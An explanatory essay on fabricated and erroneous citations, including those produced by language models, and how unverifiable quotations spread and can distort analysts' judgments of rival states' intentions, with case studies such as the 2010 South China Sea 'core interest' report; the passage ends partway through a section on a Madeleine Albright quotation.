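# Fabricated Citations in AI-Assisted Policy Research and Judgments of Rival Intentions

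## What citations do, and how analysts judge a rival's intentions

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, or a quotation from someone who never said the words. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce both, and authors have included them in research papers and government reports. This matters for foreign policy because analysts judge a rival state's intentions partly by what its officials have reportedly said.

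Suppose a think tank publishes a report on the AI policy of Norvia, an imaginary country. The report quotes Norvia's deputy minister of technology, Ilan Dreve, as saying, "The first country to reach AGI will write the rules for the rest." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) A footnote gives a speech, a city, a date and a link, but the link opens an empty page and the reader doesn't know Norvian. The reader can't tell from the report whether Dreve said it, a translator made a milder sentence stronger, or a language model generated both the quotation and the footnote while one of the authors was drafting.

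### What an author promises by citing a source

An author who cites a source promises that it exists, that it says what the author attributes to it, and that readers can find it. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, point out that readers of published research naturally assume that cited sources exist and support the claims, since reviewers and editors have already read the text. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), tells US intelligence analysts to give enough information for readers to find and retrieve each source, and to cite the most original source they can properly use. By that rule, an analyst citing a minister's speech should use the transcript rather than a newspaper story about it.

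Each kind of citation error undermines a different part of what citations are meant to guarantee. The examples below are invented, as is Norvia.

A *fabricated reference* points to a work that does not exist, so the citation fails entirely. In an invented example, a report cites "General Intelligence and National Power", an article by the Norvian minister Dreve in the *Norvian Quarterly of Strategy*. The minister and the journal exist, but the article does not. Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye because each part can look right by itself. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four models, and a manual inspection found plausible surnames from the right field in author lists that matched no paper, and well-known journals paired with titles they had never printed.

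A *bibliographic error* is a wrong detail in a reference to a real work. In an invented example, a footnote dates Dreve's speech to 2023, but he gave it in 2024. The quoted words are his, and a patient reader can still find the speech. Bibliographic errors can be hard to distinguish from fabrication, though. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and needed a category for references that blend true and false parts, such as a real title under the wrong authors. Another category covers working links attached to the wrong paper. A reviewer who clicks one sees a real publication and may look no further. A reference is best treated as fabricated only if it is not based on any identifiable work; otherwise its errors are bibliographic, however serious.

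A *quotation error* occurs when the source is real but does not say what the author cites it for. The term covers paraphrase as well as words in quotation marks. In an invented example, the report states, with a correct footnote to Dreve's speech, that Norvia plans to hand its missile forces to AI. Dreve mentioned the missile forces once in the speech, to say that officers would keep control of them. Wakeling and colleagues note that scholars often consider this error worse than a wrong date or title, because it is harder to discover and can spread false information. They also describe a milder variety, the "empty citation", where the cited work only passes on a claim from somewhere else. An example would be a footnote to a news article that itself repeats another outlet's quotation.

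An *invented quotation* attributes words to a person who never said them or a document that never contained them. In a hypothetical example, the footnote leads to the real transcript of Dreve's speech, but the quoted sentence about AGI isn't there. An invented quotation attributed to a real document is also a quotation error. It deserves its own name because readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are exact, and an analyst may go on to interpret the choice of verb.

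Finally, an *unverifiable quotation* is one that nobody can trace to a recording, a transcript or an original text. In an invented example, a newspaper reports that Dreve said the sentence at a private dinner, based on the word of one unnamed guest. He may well have said it. The only known problem is that readers can't check, so the evidence doesn't justify calling the quotation either false or established.

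Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, rank false citations by the work it takes to catch them. Looking up a title exposes most references to works that do not exist. Finding corrupted details requires comparing the citation field by field. Finding that a real source does not support the claim requires reading it, and they consider current automatic tools unreliable at this. They designed their scheme for student dissertations, where most references ought to appear in an index such as Crossref, a registry of identifiers for scholarly works. A deputy minister's remarks, the kind of source that matters most in judging a foreign government, have no entry in Crossref, so even the easiest check can require searching ministry websites in another language.

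### Capabilities and intentions

A threat assessment is a judgment of what an actor can do and what it intends to do. Norvia's data centres, chips and engineers are capabilities. Its intentions are what its government wants to use them for, and the same computers could serve hospitals, exports or a military advantage over its neighbours.

Soldiers have argued for a century about how far to trust estimates of intentions. Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a 1950s article that the CIA later declassified, recounts how the US Army after the First World War told its intelligence officers to estimate what the enemy could do and stop guessing at his plans, because the older method had allowed "too much clairvoyance". An instructor at the Army's staff school used to illustrate the problem with the story of a German commander who changed his mind four times in one day and issued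 three different orders. Kehm thought the Army had overcorrected. He argued that an enemy's attitude is as much a fact as his weapons, and that an officer who ignores it throws information away. But he granted that nobody could measure intentions as precisely as capabilities, and that the enemy might be planting evidence. He recommended using such evidence, labeling it openly, and putting it through "the most rigid tests".

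Rosato (2015), in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, gives several reasons why a rival's intentions are hard to judge. Plans to use force are private. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know them, and those people can lie. A government that plans aggression has a reason to look peaceful, while a peaceful one may want to look dangerous to deter attackers. Plans also change with new leaders or technology, so a correct reading today may be wrong in five years. Rosato concludes that great powers can never be confident that one another's intentions are peaceful.

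Not everyone shares that strong conclusion. Kehm held that a nation's intentions are easier to read than a single commander's because outsiders can observe the past conduct, domestic politics and economic pressure that shape them. Rosato replies to such arguments that historians, even with the archives open and the outcome known, still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony. Four other political scientists answered Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), an exchange on whether great powers can discern intentions at all. The dispute changes little in practice for an analyst with a deadline, because somebody will ask what the rival wants and the analyst has to answer.

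### The evidence analysts use

Analysts draw on several kinds of evidence. Officials make public statements in speeches, interviews and articles. Governments write doctrine, the manuals and strategy papers that set out how their forces and agencies should act. Budgets and contracts show spending. Deployments of forces or equipment are hard to hide because large units sit in known garrisons and have to exercise from time to time. Private reporting includes diplomats' accounts of meetings, intercepted messages and information from informants.

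Many theorists of international relations sort this evidence by how much a state gives up to produce it. A government that pulls its troops out of a neighbouring country, or joins a treaty that really constrains it, gives up something an aggressor would be reluctant to give up. Peaceful and aggressive governments could both make a friendly speech without giving anything up, so the speech does not help observers tell them apart. Theorists call this "cheap talk" and advise observers to disregard it.

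Leaders do not take that advice. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, plus interviews with former officials, to trace which evidence people relied on in three episodes: Britain's reading of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American readings of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. Neville Chamberlain and other British officials repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances and his writings. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet aims. The intelligence services in both countries relied instead on counts of weapons, though they sometimes deferred to the politicians' impressions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled keeping in mind at briefings that the president had "met with Brezhnev last week", something Turner had not done.

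Yarhi-Milo explains the pattern partly by vividness. People remember information that is concrete, personal and emotionally engaging, and they give it more weight than an inventory of missiles or the text of a doctrinal manual, even when these are more reliable. The study has little direct bearing on quotations in think-tank reports, because it deals mostly with private words and face-to-face impressions, leaves out public statements that commit a leader before a home audience, and ends its latest case with the Cold War. Still, a false quotation could do little damage if leaders behaved as the theory of cheap talk recommends, and in these three cases they did not. It seems reasonable to expect a reader to remember one menacing sentence from a named official longer than a budget table.

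A fabricated citation can also be to a defence strategy or a contract for military AI, rather than a speech. An analyst would then record it as evidence of doctrine or spending, which careful analysts trust more than talk.

Misjudged intentions are dangerous because of the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, British ministers concluded that it could only be meant for use against Britain. They argued that their own fleet posed no comparable threat because no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer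 to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but says the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were. Each side could count the other's ships, but they disagreed about what the ships were for. A state that mistakes defence for preparation to attack will usually arm in response, which alarms the other side further.

### Language models and retrieval

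A language model is an AI system that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of writing and uses them to produce text, repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. Footnotes put surname, year, title and journal in a fixed order, so a model can produce a well-formed one whether or not the work exists. The resulting citations cover most of the range of errors described above. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found accurate references, real papers with the wrong attribution, and plausible inventions put together from real components.

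Retrieval means giving the model documents found by search, so that it need not answer from memory. Software searches the web or a private collection and adds what it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's question. The web-search function in many chatbots works this way. Retrieval helps, but Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, observes that errors persist because the model is still predicting words. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, a summary that a model writes for search users, took an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers from a real source and presented it as fact. Models can also invent sources even when they have search results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models invented 3–13% of web addresses in its tests.

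### From a false source to a changed judgment

A false source passes through several steps before it can affect what one government thinks of another, and somebody may check and stop it at any of them. A model generates it, perhaps in answer to a request for evidence. A writer puts it into a draft without looking it up, and other writers copy it from the finished text. A journal, a think tank or a ministry publishes it. An analyst who follows the rival state then reads the publication, treats the quotation or document as evidence, and revises an estimate of what the rival wants.

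Public evidence tracks fabricated citations only as far as publication. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes false references in threat reports from the EU's cybersecurity agency, in a draft national AI policy that South Africa withdrew, and in a US government health report.

The last link, from an AI-fabricated source to a changed judgment of a rival state, is an inference. George acknowledges that there is no public case of AI-generated citations undermining a nuclear assessment. No documented public case has surfaced of such a citation changing a state's view of another's aims in AI, either. The inference rests on the facts that false references have got into official documents and that leaders have drawn conclusions about adversaries from words alone. This may never have happened, but outsiders would have trouble knowing, because governments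 keep most threat assessments secret and, under the ODNI directive, US agencies remove the sourcing from those they release publicly.

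## How often citations were wrong before language models

People miscited sources long before chatbots existed, so a false footnote in a report on Norvia would not prove that a language model was involved. Medical researchers have been measuring how often such errors occur since the 1980s, and their best current estimate is that about one quotation in six is wrong in some way. Researchers need a figure like this to tell whether AI has made citations worse.

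### How a quotation-accuracy study works

In this research, a "quotation" is any passage that cites a source for a claim, and a "reference" is an entry in the list of sources. The first study was probably by De Lacey, Record and Wade, who examined six medical journals in 1985. Most researchers since then have drawn a random sample of references from published articles and obtained the works cited. Specialists in the field, ideally two working independently, then check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for.

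The raters then grade each error as major or minor. An error is major if the source contradicts the claim, fails to support it or has nothing to do with it. De Lacey's team found an article stating that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but citing sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong or generalises too far without changing the gist. For example, one author wrote of "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, report that the 1985 study found quotation errors in 15% of 300 references, and that 6.3% of the references were seriously misleading.

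Grading takes judgment, so many teams report how far their raters agreed. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found an average kappa of 0.73 across the seven studies that reported it, which is good agreement. But one team of surgeons calculated kappa for minor errors alone and got only 0.26, so the rates for major errors deserve more trust.

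Studies of this kind miss most fabricated references because raters can't compare a claim with a source they can't find. Jergas and Baethge dropped such references from their totals. Invented works did appear before AI. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources in medical articles may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". The rates below concern the misquoted and inapplicable ones.

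### One quotation in six

Several reviews have combined the results of these studies. Wager and Middleton wrote an early one, *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The table compares it with three later reviews. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty about the average.

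| Review | Studies of quotation errors | Errors counted per | All quotation errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (searches to 2007) | 20 | varies by study | 20% (median) | not given |
| Jergas and Baethge (2015) | 28 | mostly references | 25.4% (19.5–32.4) | 11.9% (8.4–16.6) |
| Mogull (2017) | 15 | quotations | 14.5% (10.5–18.6) | about 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas (2025) | 46 | quotations | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) | 8.0% (6.4–10.0) |

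The 2025 review is the appropriate baseline. It covers 32,074 quotations from 14 countries, in articles published between 1984 and 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so language models can have caused almost none of these errors. Baethge and Jergas say their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

About half of the errors were major, so roughly one quotation in twelve cited a source that did not support the claim at all. Minor errors affected 7.8% of quotations, and 5.3% were secondary quotations, also called empty citations. (The three rates add up to more than the overall 16.9% because different sets of studies reported each one.) In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations highly important to the article's message and 74% moderately important.

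Error rates varied widely around the average. The review's 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, runs from 5% to 46%. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite them, had lower error rates, but the relationship was weak, so a journal's prestige is a poor guide to its error rate.

The error rate fell from 25.4% to 16.9% between Baethge and Jergas's two reviews because the pair changed how they counted errors, not because authors had become more careful. When they applied the new method to the 28 studies from the 2015 review, the earlier figure dropped to 17.0%. They also looked for a trend across four decades of quotations and found that the rate had barely changed.

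### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap between "one in four" and "one in six" comes from whether errors are divided by the number of references or the number of quotations. Mogull calculated the rate both ways. The 15 studies in that review found 804 errors in a sample of 3,337 references, a rate of 24.1%. But authors often cite the same work several times in an article, in one case 13 times. Four of the studies had counted both references and quotations, and they averaged 1.66 quotations per reference. At that ratio, the sample contained about 5,535 quotations, and the same 804 errors give a rate of 14.5%.

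This correction may go too far. Baethge and Jergas made a similar correction for 22 of their 46 studies, using 1.56 quotations per reference. Those 22 studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the 24 that needed no estimate. One possible reason is that some teams checked only one quotation per reference, so multiplying the references by 1.56 adds quotations that nobody examined and lowers the rate. Other teams recorded only the worst of several quotations of the same work, which raises the rate. Baethge and Jergas consider their overall figure more likely too low than too high, and the true average for medicine could be nearer one in five.

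Raters also differ in strictness. If an article says that psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites three papers, a strict rater would require a source that says there was a long debate. In a study of their own journal, Baethge and a colleague accepted such a citation if the three papers were examples of the debate, and most teams seem to have been about as lenient. Teams differ more over indirect references, which some count as minor errors and others exclude. Excluding them where possible lowered the 2015 estimate from 25.4% to 21.5%. Mogull excludes them from the main rate and reports them separately, at 10.4%.

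The choice of journals may also affect the measured error rate. Two teams examined orthopaedic journals a year or two apart with very similar methods, and by Mogull's recalculation one found errors in 34.2% of quotations and the other in 17.9%. But their rates for the *American Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, which both had sampled, were 22.8% and 20.0%, so much of the gap probably came from the journals they did not share.

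### "One in four references is wrong"

Bibliographic errors are distinct from quotation errors and more common. Across 66 surveys of reference accuracy, Cochrane reports median rates of 38% for bibliographic errors and 20% for quotation errors.

Writers often conflate the two. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who recently audited fake references as writing that "approximately one in four references in medical journal articles contains errors", which they took as confirmation that peer reviewers do not routinely verify references. One in four matches the 2015 estimate of quotation errors. If the figure comes from that estimate, it describes real works that authors misreported or cited at second hand, and checking whether those works exist would have caught almost none of the errors.

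Even specialists make citation errors. Millares-Martin (2019), in *Dealing with Misquotations Constructively*, says de Lacey's team found a misquotation rate of 24%, but they found a rate of 15%; the 24% was for bibliographic errors. Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, reproduces a speech in which Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, said that 17% of citations in "the general literature" misrepresent the papers they cite. The meta-analysis that found this rate covers only medicine, and its 17% includes secondary quotations, which may report a finding correctly.

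### Outside medicine

Other fields have fewer studies, but the results are similar. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (2020) checked 250 random citations and found errors in 25%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The citations came in equal numbers from *Science*, *Nature* and three other leading journals, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals 'wrong or misleading'* (2020). In ecology, one team checked 306 references and found that 7.2% did not support the claim and another 11.1% were ambiguous. The College Fix's *1 in 4 citations in leading history journals are inaccurate* reports a study that found about the same error rate in history as in other disciplines.

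Political science is closer than medicine to the subject of rival intentions. *Standard Errors?*, a poster by librarians and political scientists at NTNU, a Norwegian university, describes a method for measuring quotation errors in the field's top five journals. The team drew 50 random references from each journal and added passages where an article cited the same reference more than once. This method would produce an error rate comparable with those in medicine, but only for scholarly articles, which go through peer review and mostly cite other scholarly work.

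*The accuracy and accessibility of cited evidence* (Hui, Sheridan Rains and colleagues, 2019) is the closest thing to an audit of policy research. It checked 236 factual statements against the sources cited for them. The statements came from ten British government documents on mental health, including a Ministry of Defence strategy for the wellbeing of service personnel. Of the statements, 59.7% were accurate, 21.2% had minor errors and 19.1% had major errors. The rate of major errors was more than twice that in the medical literature.

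Some of the major errors were plain mismatches between claim and source. One document cited a handbook on the unit costs of health and social care for a claim about the physical health of people with psychosis. Another described a systematic review of trials on exercise and depression, but its footnote cited a paper about people who had kept weight off.

Hui and colleagues also recorded whether readers could follow the references to the evidence. They classed 15.3% of the references as indirect. A further 7.6% were "dead ends", such as a leaflet that repeats the claim without evidence, and 4.7% were impossible to find. One statement credited "Sawyer et al. 2007", a work that appeared nowhere else in the document. Readers might well have attributed that error to a chatbot if the document had been published in 2025.

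This is a small study, and its authors urge caution in comparing it with the medical ones. The second rater checked only a third of the statements. All ten documents dealt with health, and the team considered only documents with at least ten references to scientific articles, which excluded the many that had no references. The study does show that official documents can have high error rates without help from AI, but it doesn't measure how often think tanks misquote foreign ministers.

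The rate of citation errors in policy research on rivals' intentions before language models is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it was higher than in medicine. Many of the sources are in a language that neither the author nor the editor reads, so a mistranslation can pass for an accurate quotation. Ministries move or delete web pages, and many policy reports, like officials' speeches, are missing from scholarly indexes. Hui and colleagues knew of no rules on referencing for policy documents, in Britain or internationally. Auditors would also have to decide how to count unverifiable quotations, such as remarks by anonymous officials. If auditors excluded these quotations, as medical researchers exclude sources they can't find, the measured rate would leave out some of the least reliable evidence.

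There are also reasons to think policy reports could have fewer citation errors. Many of their footnotes support simple facts, such as the date of a speech or the size of a budget, which are easier to get right than a clinical statistic. Authors can copy quotations from a speech directly from the transcript. The lack of peer review may also matter less than it seems, since peer-reviewed medical journals still get about one quotation in six wrong. Cochrane did find an association between more intensive editing and fewer errors in references, so a think tank with a conscientious editor might do better than many journals. Jergas and Baethge suggest that explanatory footnotes, common in the humanities, make a misleading citation harder to get away with, though they knew of no study testing this. The result from history, where footnotes are customary, gives the idea little support.

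### A report with 200 footnotes

Suppose a think tank's report on Norvia has 200 footnotes, each citing one source for one claim. At the pooled medical rate of 16.9%, about 34 would be wrong in some way, and at 8.0% about 16 would contain a major error. The confidence interval gives a range of 28 to 40 wrong footnotes, but it describes the average across many studies. The prediction interval, which better suits a new and different set of citations, gives a range of 10 to 92. Hui and colleagues' rates would give 81 wrong footnotes, 38 of them with major errors. None of these numbers comes from research on foreign policy, so they illustrate the scale of the problem but aren't a forecast for any actual report.

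The total also matters less than where the errors fall. Most of the 200 footnotes would support background facts. If the report's judgment of Norvia's intentions depends on five quotations from officials, and each has an 8% chance of a major error, the chance that at least one has a major error is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may well not be, because an author who relies on a bad translation of one of Dreve's speeches has probably used the same translator for the rest.

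## How an unverifiable quotation becomes accepted fact

Researchers who measure citation errors check each article against its own sources, so their error rates don't show what happens when other authors copy a mistake. A quotation that nobody can trace may appear in dozens of publications within months, and by then most readers have no reason to doubt it. None of the cases below involves a language model.

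### The usual steps

The newspaper reports that Ilan Dreve, the Norvian deputy minister, told a private dinner that the first country to reach AGI would write the rules for the rest, and it attributes the remark to one unnamed guest. A foreign blogger translates the story, and a think-tank author takes the sentence from the blog without looking up the newspaper. To make the sentence read better, the author leaves out the guest and writes only that Dreve "said" it.

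Three more reports repeat the sentence, each citing a different earlier report. An analyst who finds it in four places may take them for four independent sources and become far too confident in it. A minister in a neighbouring country then uses the sentence in a speech, and after that writers can cite the minister. Dreve's office eventually issues a denial in Norvian, but hardly anyone who repeated the remark notices.

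An unverifiable quotation can become accepted fact without anyone lying, because each writer trusts the previous one. That trust is usually reasonable and saves time. In practice, a quotation may skip some of these steps or go through them in a different order.

### Copying a reference without looking it up

Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* uses repeated misprints to estimate how often scientists copy references from one another. If two papers give the same wrong page number for a source, the later one probably copied the reference from another paper's list.

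They tried this on a famous physics paper from 1973 with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. Suppose that the 45 authors who first made each misprint had worked from the original paper. The other 151 repeated an existing misprint, so they must have copied. If D is the number of distinct misprints and T the total, the share of authors who did not copy is

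R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

This is an upper limit, because some of the 45 probably made their misprints while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the paper in the reference list of an earlier one. With probability R the author consults the original or a reliable database, and otherwise copies the entry. In either case the author may introduce a fresh misprint. With N as the total number of citations, the model gives

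R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22.

The result falls to 0.17 after allowing for the first citation, which was presumably correct. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore estimated that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original. Their follow-up on twelve well-known papers, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, put the share of copied citations at 70–90%.

The word "read" is too strong for what the method can show, because a scientist can study a paper carefully and still paste the reference from another list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rule this out, though they think it natural to assume that people who copy a reference haven't read the work.

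Their first paper also exaggerated how unlikely a coincidence would be. It counted 10,000 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong, but there are only about 36 (nine wrong digits in each of four places). The follow-up has a better argument. If there were just 50 likely misprints, all equally common, chance would produce about four copies of each among the 196 misprints, but the most common one appeared 78 times.

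Other objections change the estimate modestly. Some authors repeated their own misprints in several papers, and allowing for this raises the upper limit from 23% to 29%. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints in the citing articles, they found that 16 were errors in the citation database. The method works only for famous papers, because others don't collect enough misprints, and authors are more likely to come across a famous paper in someone else's reference list. For one physics journal as a whole, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about a third of citing authors had consulted the original.

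The 20% figure should not be applied to policy reports. The tracing method is more useful because it works on any text with a recognisable flaw, including quotations. The follow-up gives an example from sociology, in which Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. Seven later papers cited the Coles and quoted the same passage, and six of them reproduced all three distortions, presenting inaccurate words as a direct quotation from a real book.

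### From "may" to "does"

Copying explains how a quotation spreads, but not how it gains authority. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied how one medical claim became authoritative. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. In PubMed, the main index of medical research, Greenberg found 242 English-language papers that addressed the claim, linked by 675 citations. He sorted the citations into supportive, neutral and critical, then calculated which papers had become authorities, much as a search engine ranks pages by the links they receive.

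Four papers with experimental data supported the claim and had become authorities. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this body of data, even though nobody had refuted the other six.

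Greenberg counted every chain of citations linking one paper to another in support of the claim and found that 95% of them ran through four review articles by a single research group. The reviews contained no new data on the question. He calls this growth in support without new evidence "amplification". To test how much the neglect of contrary data mattered, he built a simulated network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical papers available at the time. In that network, five of the six critical papers became authorities too.

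Later citations dropped qualifiers. One of the supportive papers had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later author cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations about this timing, nine of which led to papers that didn't discuss it. Three papers cited another study as confirming the main claim, although that study had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

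Some of these distortions reached research funders. Greenberg obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and eight contained biased citations or invented support. The agency released only nine of the 27 he requested, so the proportion may not be typical.

Greenberg examined only one claim, about amyloid, and did not test whether it was true. Deciding whether a sentence supports or criticises the claim also takes judgment, and a second investigator checked 17% of the papers. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while an article questioning its effectiveness received two citations. Two examples can't establish how common the problem is, but they show that it can arise in fields with peer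 review and searchable literature, which policy research often lacks.

### The South China Sea as a "core interest"

Chinese officials use the term "core interest" for matters on which they refuse to bargain, above all Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. In late April 2010 the *New York Times* reported that China had given the South China Sea the same status. According to the article, Chinese officials had said so in March at a meeting with James Steinberg, the deputy secretary of state, and Jeffrey Bader, the White House's senior Asia adviser. The Chinese side included Dai Bingguo, who was in charge of foreign policy. The newspaper's only source was an unnamed US official.

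The wording mattered because China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others have competing claims in the sea, and China had until then said it was willing to negotiate. Calling the sea a core interest would have implied that China's claims were no longer negotiable.

Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, traced the story's spread with a method much like the one used for misprints. The *Times* article had described the sea as a core interest "on par with" Taiwan and Tibet. Johnston searched a news database and Google's index of blogs for pieces that repeated the claim in language specific to that article, especially "on par with." At least 36% of later US media coverage up to late 2011, and at least 51% of the English-language blogs that mentioned the claim, drew on the article and its single source.

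Both figures are probably too low, as Johnston notes, because the search missed everyone who paraphrased. A few writers could have used "on par with" independently, since it is a common phrase, but far more writers probably reworded the story.

The report seemed to have several sources, and readers had little chance of noticing their common origin. Swaine, in *China's Assertive Behavior*, found that many outlets repeated the story without crediting the *New York Times*, and suspected that some reporters had interviewed the same official. Xinhua, China's state news agency, repeated the claim within days, so anyone who checked the American story against the Chinese press would have found apparent confirmation. Many Chinese analysts believed the claim, and Johnston met Chinese military officers who were surprised to learn that their own diplomats had never said what was reported.

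Bader, who was at the March meeting, later wrote in a book that no Chinese official there had called the sea a core interest. Other US officials told Swaine and Johnston the same in private. But Swaine's informants said the Chinese had listed the sea among several issues on which they wanted American understanding and deference. The newspaper's source may therefore have greatly exaggerated a real attempt to raise the sea's importance. Swaine also searched official Chinese statements and found none that publicly called the sea a core interest.

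Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, however, told an Australian interviewer that Dai had called the sea a core interest at another meeting, in May 2010. Swaine found no such statement in Dai's opening and closing remarks, and a well-placed US official told him that only a more junior Chinese official had raised the subject. Swaine suggests that Dai might have said it to Clinton privately, that she misremembered or confused Dai with the junior official, or that she knew it was untrue and wanted to deter China from making the claim. Johnston adds that she might have been remembering a memo about the alleged statement. If so, the rumour had influenced her memory, but this is a guess.

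Bader is the only named official who denies the story, and the others are as anonymous as the one who started it. There is no public transcript, so "unverifiable" is a safer label than "false". Still, Johnston has good grounds for concluding that the source was probably wrong, because several people with access to the facts contradict the report of the March meeting and the official Chinese record doesn't support it.

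China's government could have settled the matter with a plain denial, but it did little for months. A senior official explained to Johnston that the foreign ministry could not announce that the sea was not a core interest, because China might want to declare it one later. It also could not say the newspaper's source was wrong without angering nationalists at home. From August 2010, the government instead let well-connected academics cast doubt on the story. In September, the premier, Wen Jiabao, listed China's core interests at the United Nations and left out the South China Sea. An analyst who took China's silence as confirmation would have misread a government that was embarrassed by the story but unwilling to look weak.

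The story also fitted some real events. Johnston argues that most talk of a newly assertive China in 2010 was mistaken, but he concedes that China's military and paramilitary presence in the South China Sea had become more active. He calls the sea perhaps the only example where China's rhetoric and practice hardened fairly sharply. Readers who believed the quotation were therefore partly right about the direction of Chinese policy, but it misled them about how far that policy had gone by suggesting that China had ruled out negotiation.

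### Why specialists went along

Jerdén (2014), in *The Assertive China Narrative*, sees less change in the South China Sea than Johnston does. China lengthened an annual fishing ban dating from 1999 and sent the United Nations a map that made its claims more ambiguous. But the deadliest incidents Jerdén found came earlier. Chinese law enforcement vessels killed nine Vietnamese fishermen in 2005, and the navy sank a fishing boat in 2007, killing another.

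Journalists and bloggers might repeat a story because they don't know the history, but Jerdén also asks why so many scholars of Chinese foreign policy accepted that China had suddenly changed course. Johnston largely leaves this question aside. Jerdén suggests six reasons.

Part of his answer is an informational cascade, in which people believe something because others appear to believe it. Even specialists have to take most facts from colleagues. Once the idea of a newly assertive China was familiar, they could use it to interpret events that didn't support it. One analyst at the International Crisis Group described continuity in China's policy on North Korea, then presented that policy as the latest example of growing assertiveness.

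Scholars also tend to be more interested in explaining a change than in establishing that it happened. Many already expected a rising power to become aggressive, so the story fit their expectations. Because China makes policy in private, specialists have long looked for clues in small changes in official wording. Jerdén thinks this habit led some of them to mistake louder nationalist debate for a new government policy.

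The other two explanations are political. Supporters of engagement with China had become disillusioned by its repression at home and may have checked accusations against it less carefully. Scholars who moved between universities, think tanks and government may have been slow to attack an idea that suited American policy. Jerdén knew of no internationally prominent scholar who rejected the idea in the Western media between 2009 and 2012.

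He presents these explanations as hypotheses and does not test them. They also concern the whole story of Chinese assertiveness, of which the "core interest" report was one part. The effect on policy is just as uncertain. Johnston warned that such talk could narrow the options American leaders consider. Jerdén goes further and calls the belief in a newly assertive China the main reason for the US decision in 2011 to shift forces towards Asia. But he doesn't show what Washington would have done without that belief, let alone without this quotation. The Americans who had attended the March meeting also knew what they had heard there without relying on a newspaper report.

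### Madeleine Albright and Siberia

Many people in Russia believe that Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, called it unfair for Russia alone to own Siberia and its resources. There is no record of her saying so. *Did Madeleine Albright Ever Covet Siberia?*, a fact-check by the US government-funded broadcaster Voice of America, traces the remark as far back as February 2005, when the film director Nikita Mikhalkov mentioned it in a newspaper interview. It appeared on an internet forum in June. The television presenter Alexei Pushkov also cited it that year, but when his editor later asked him about it, he couldn't remember where he had seen it.

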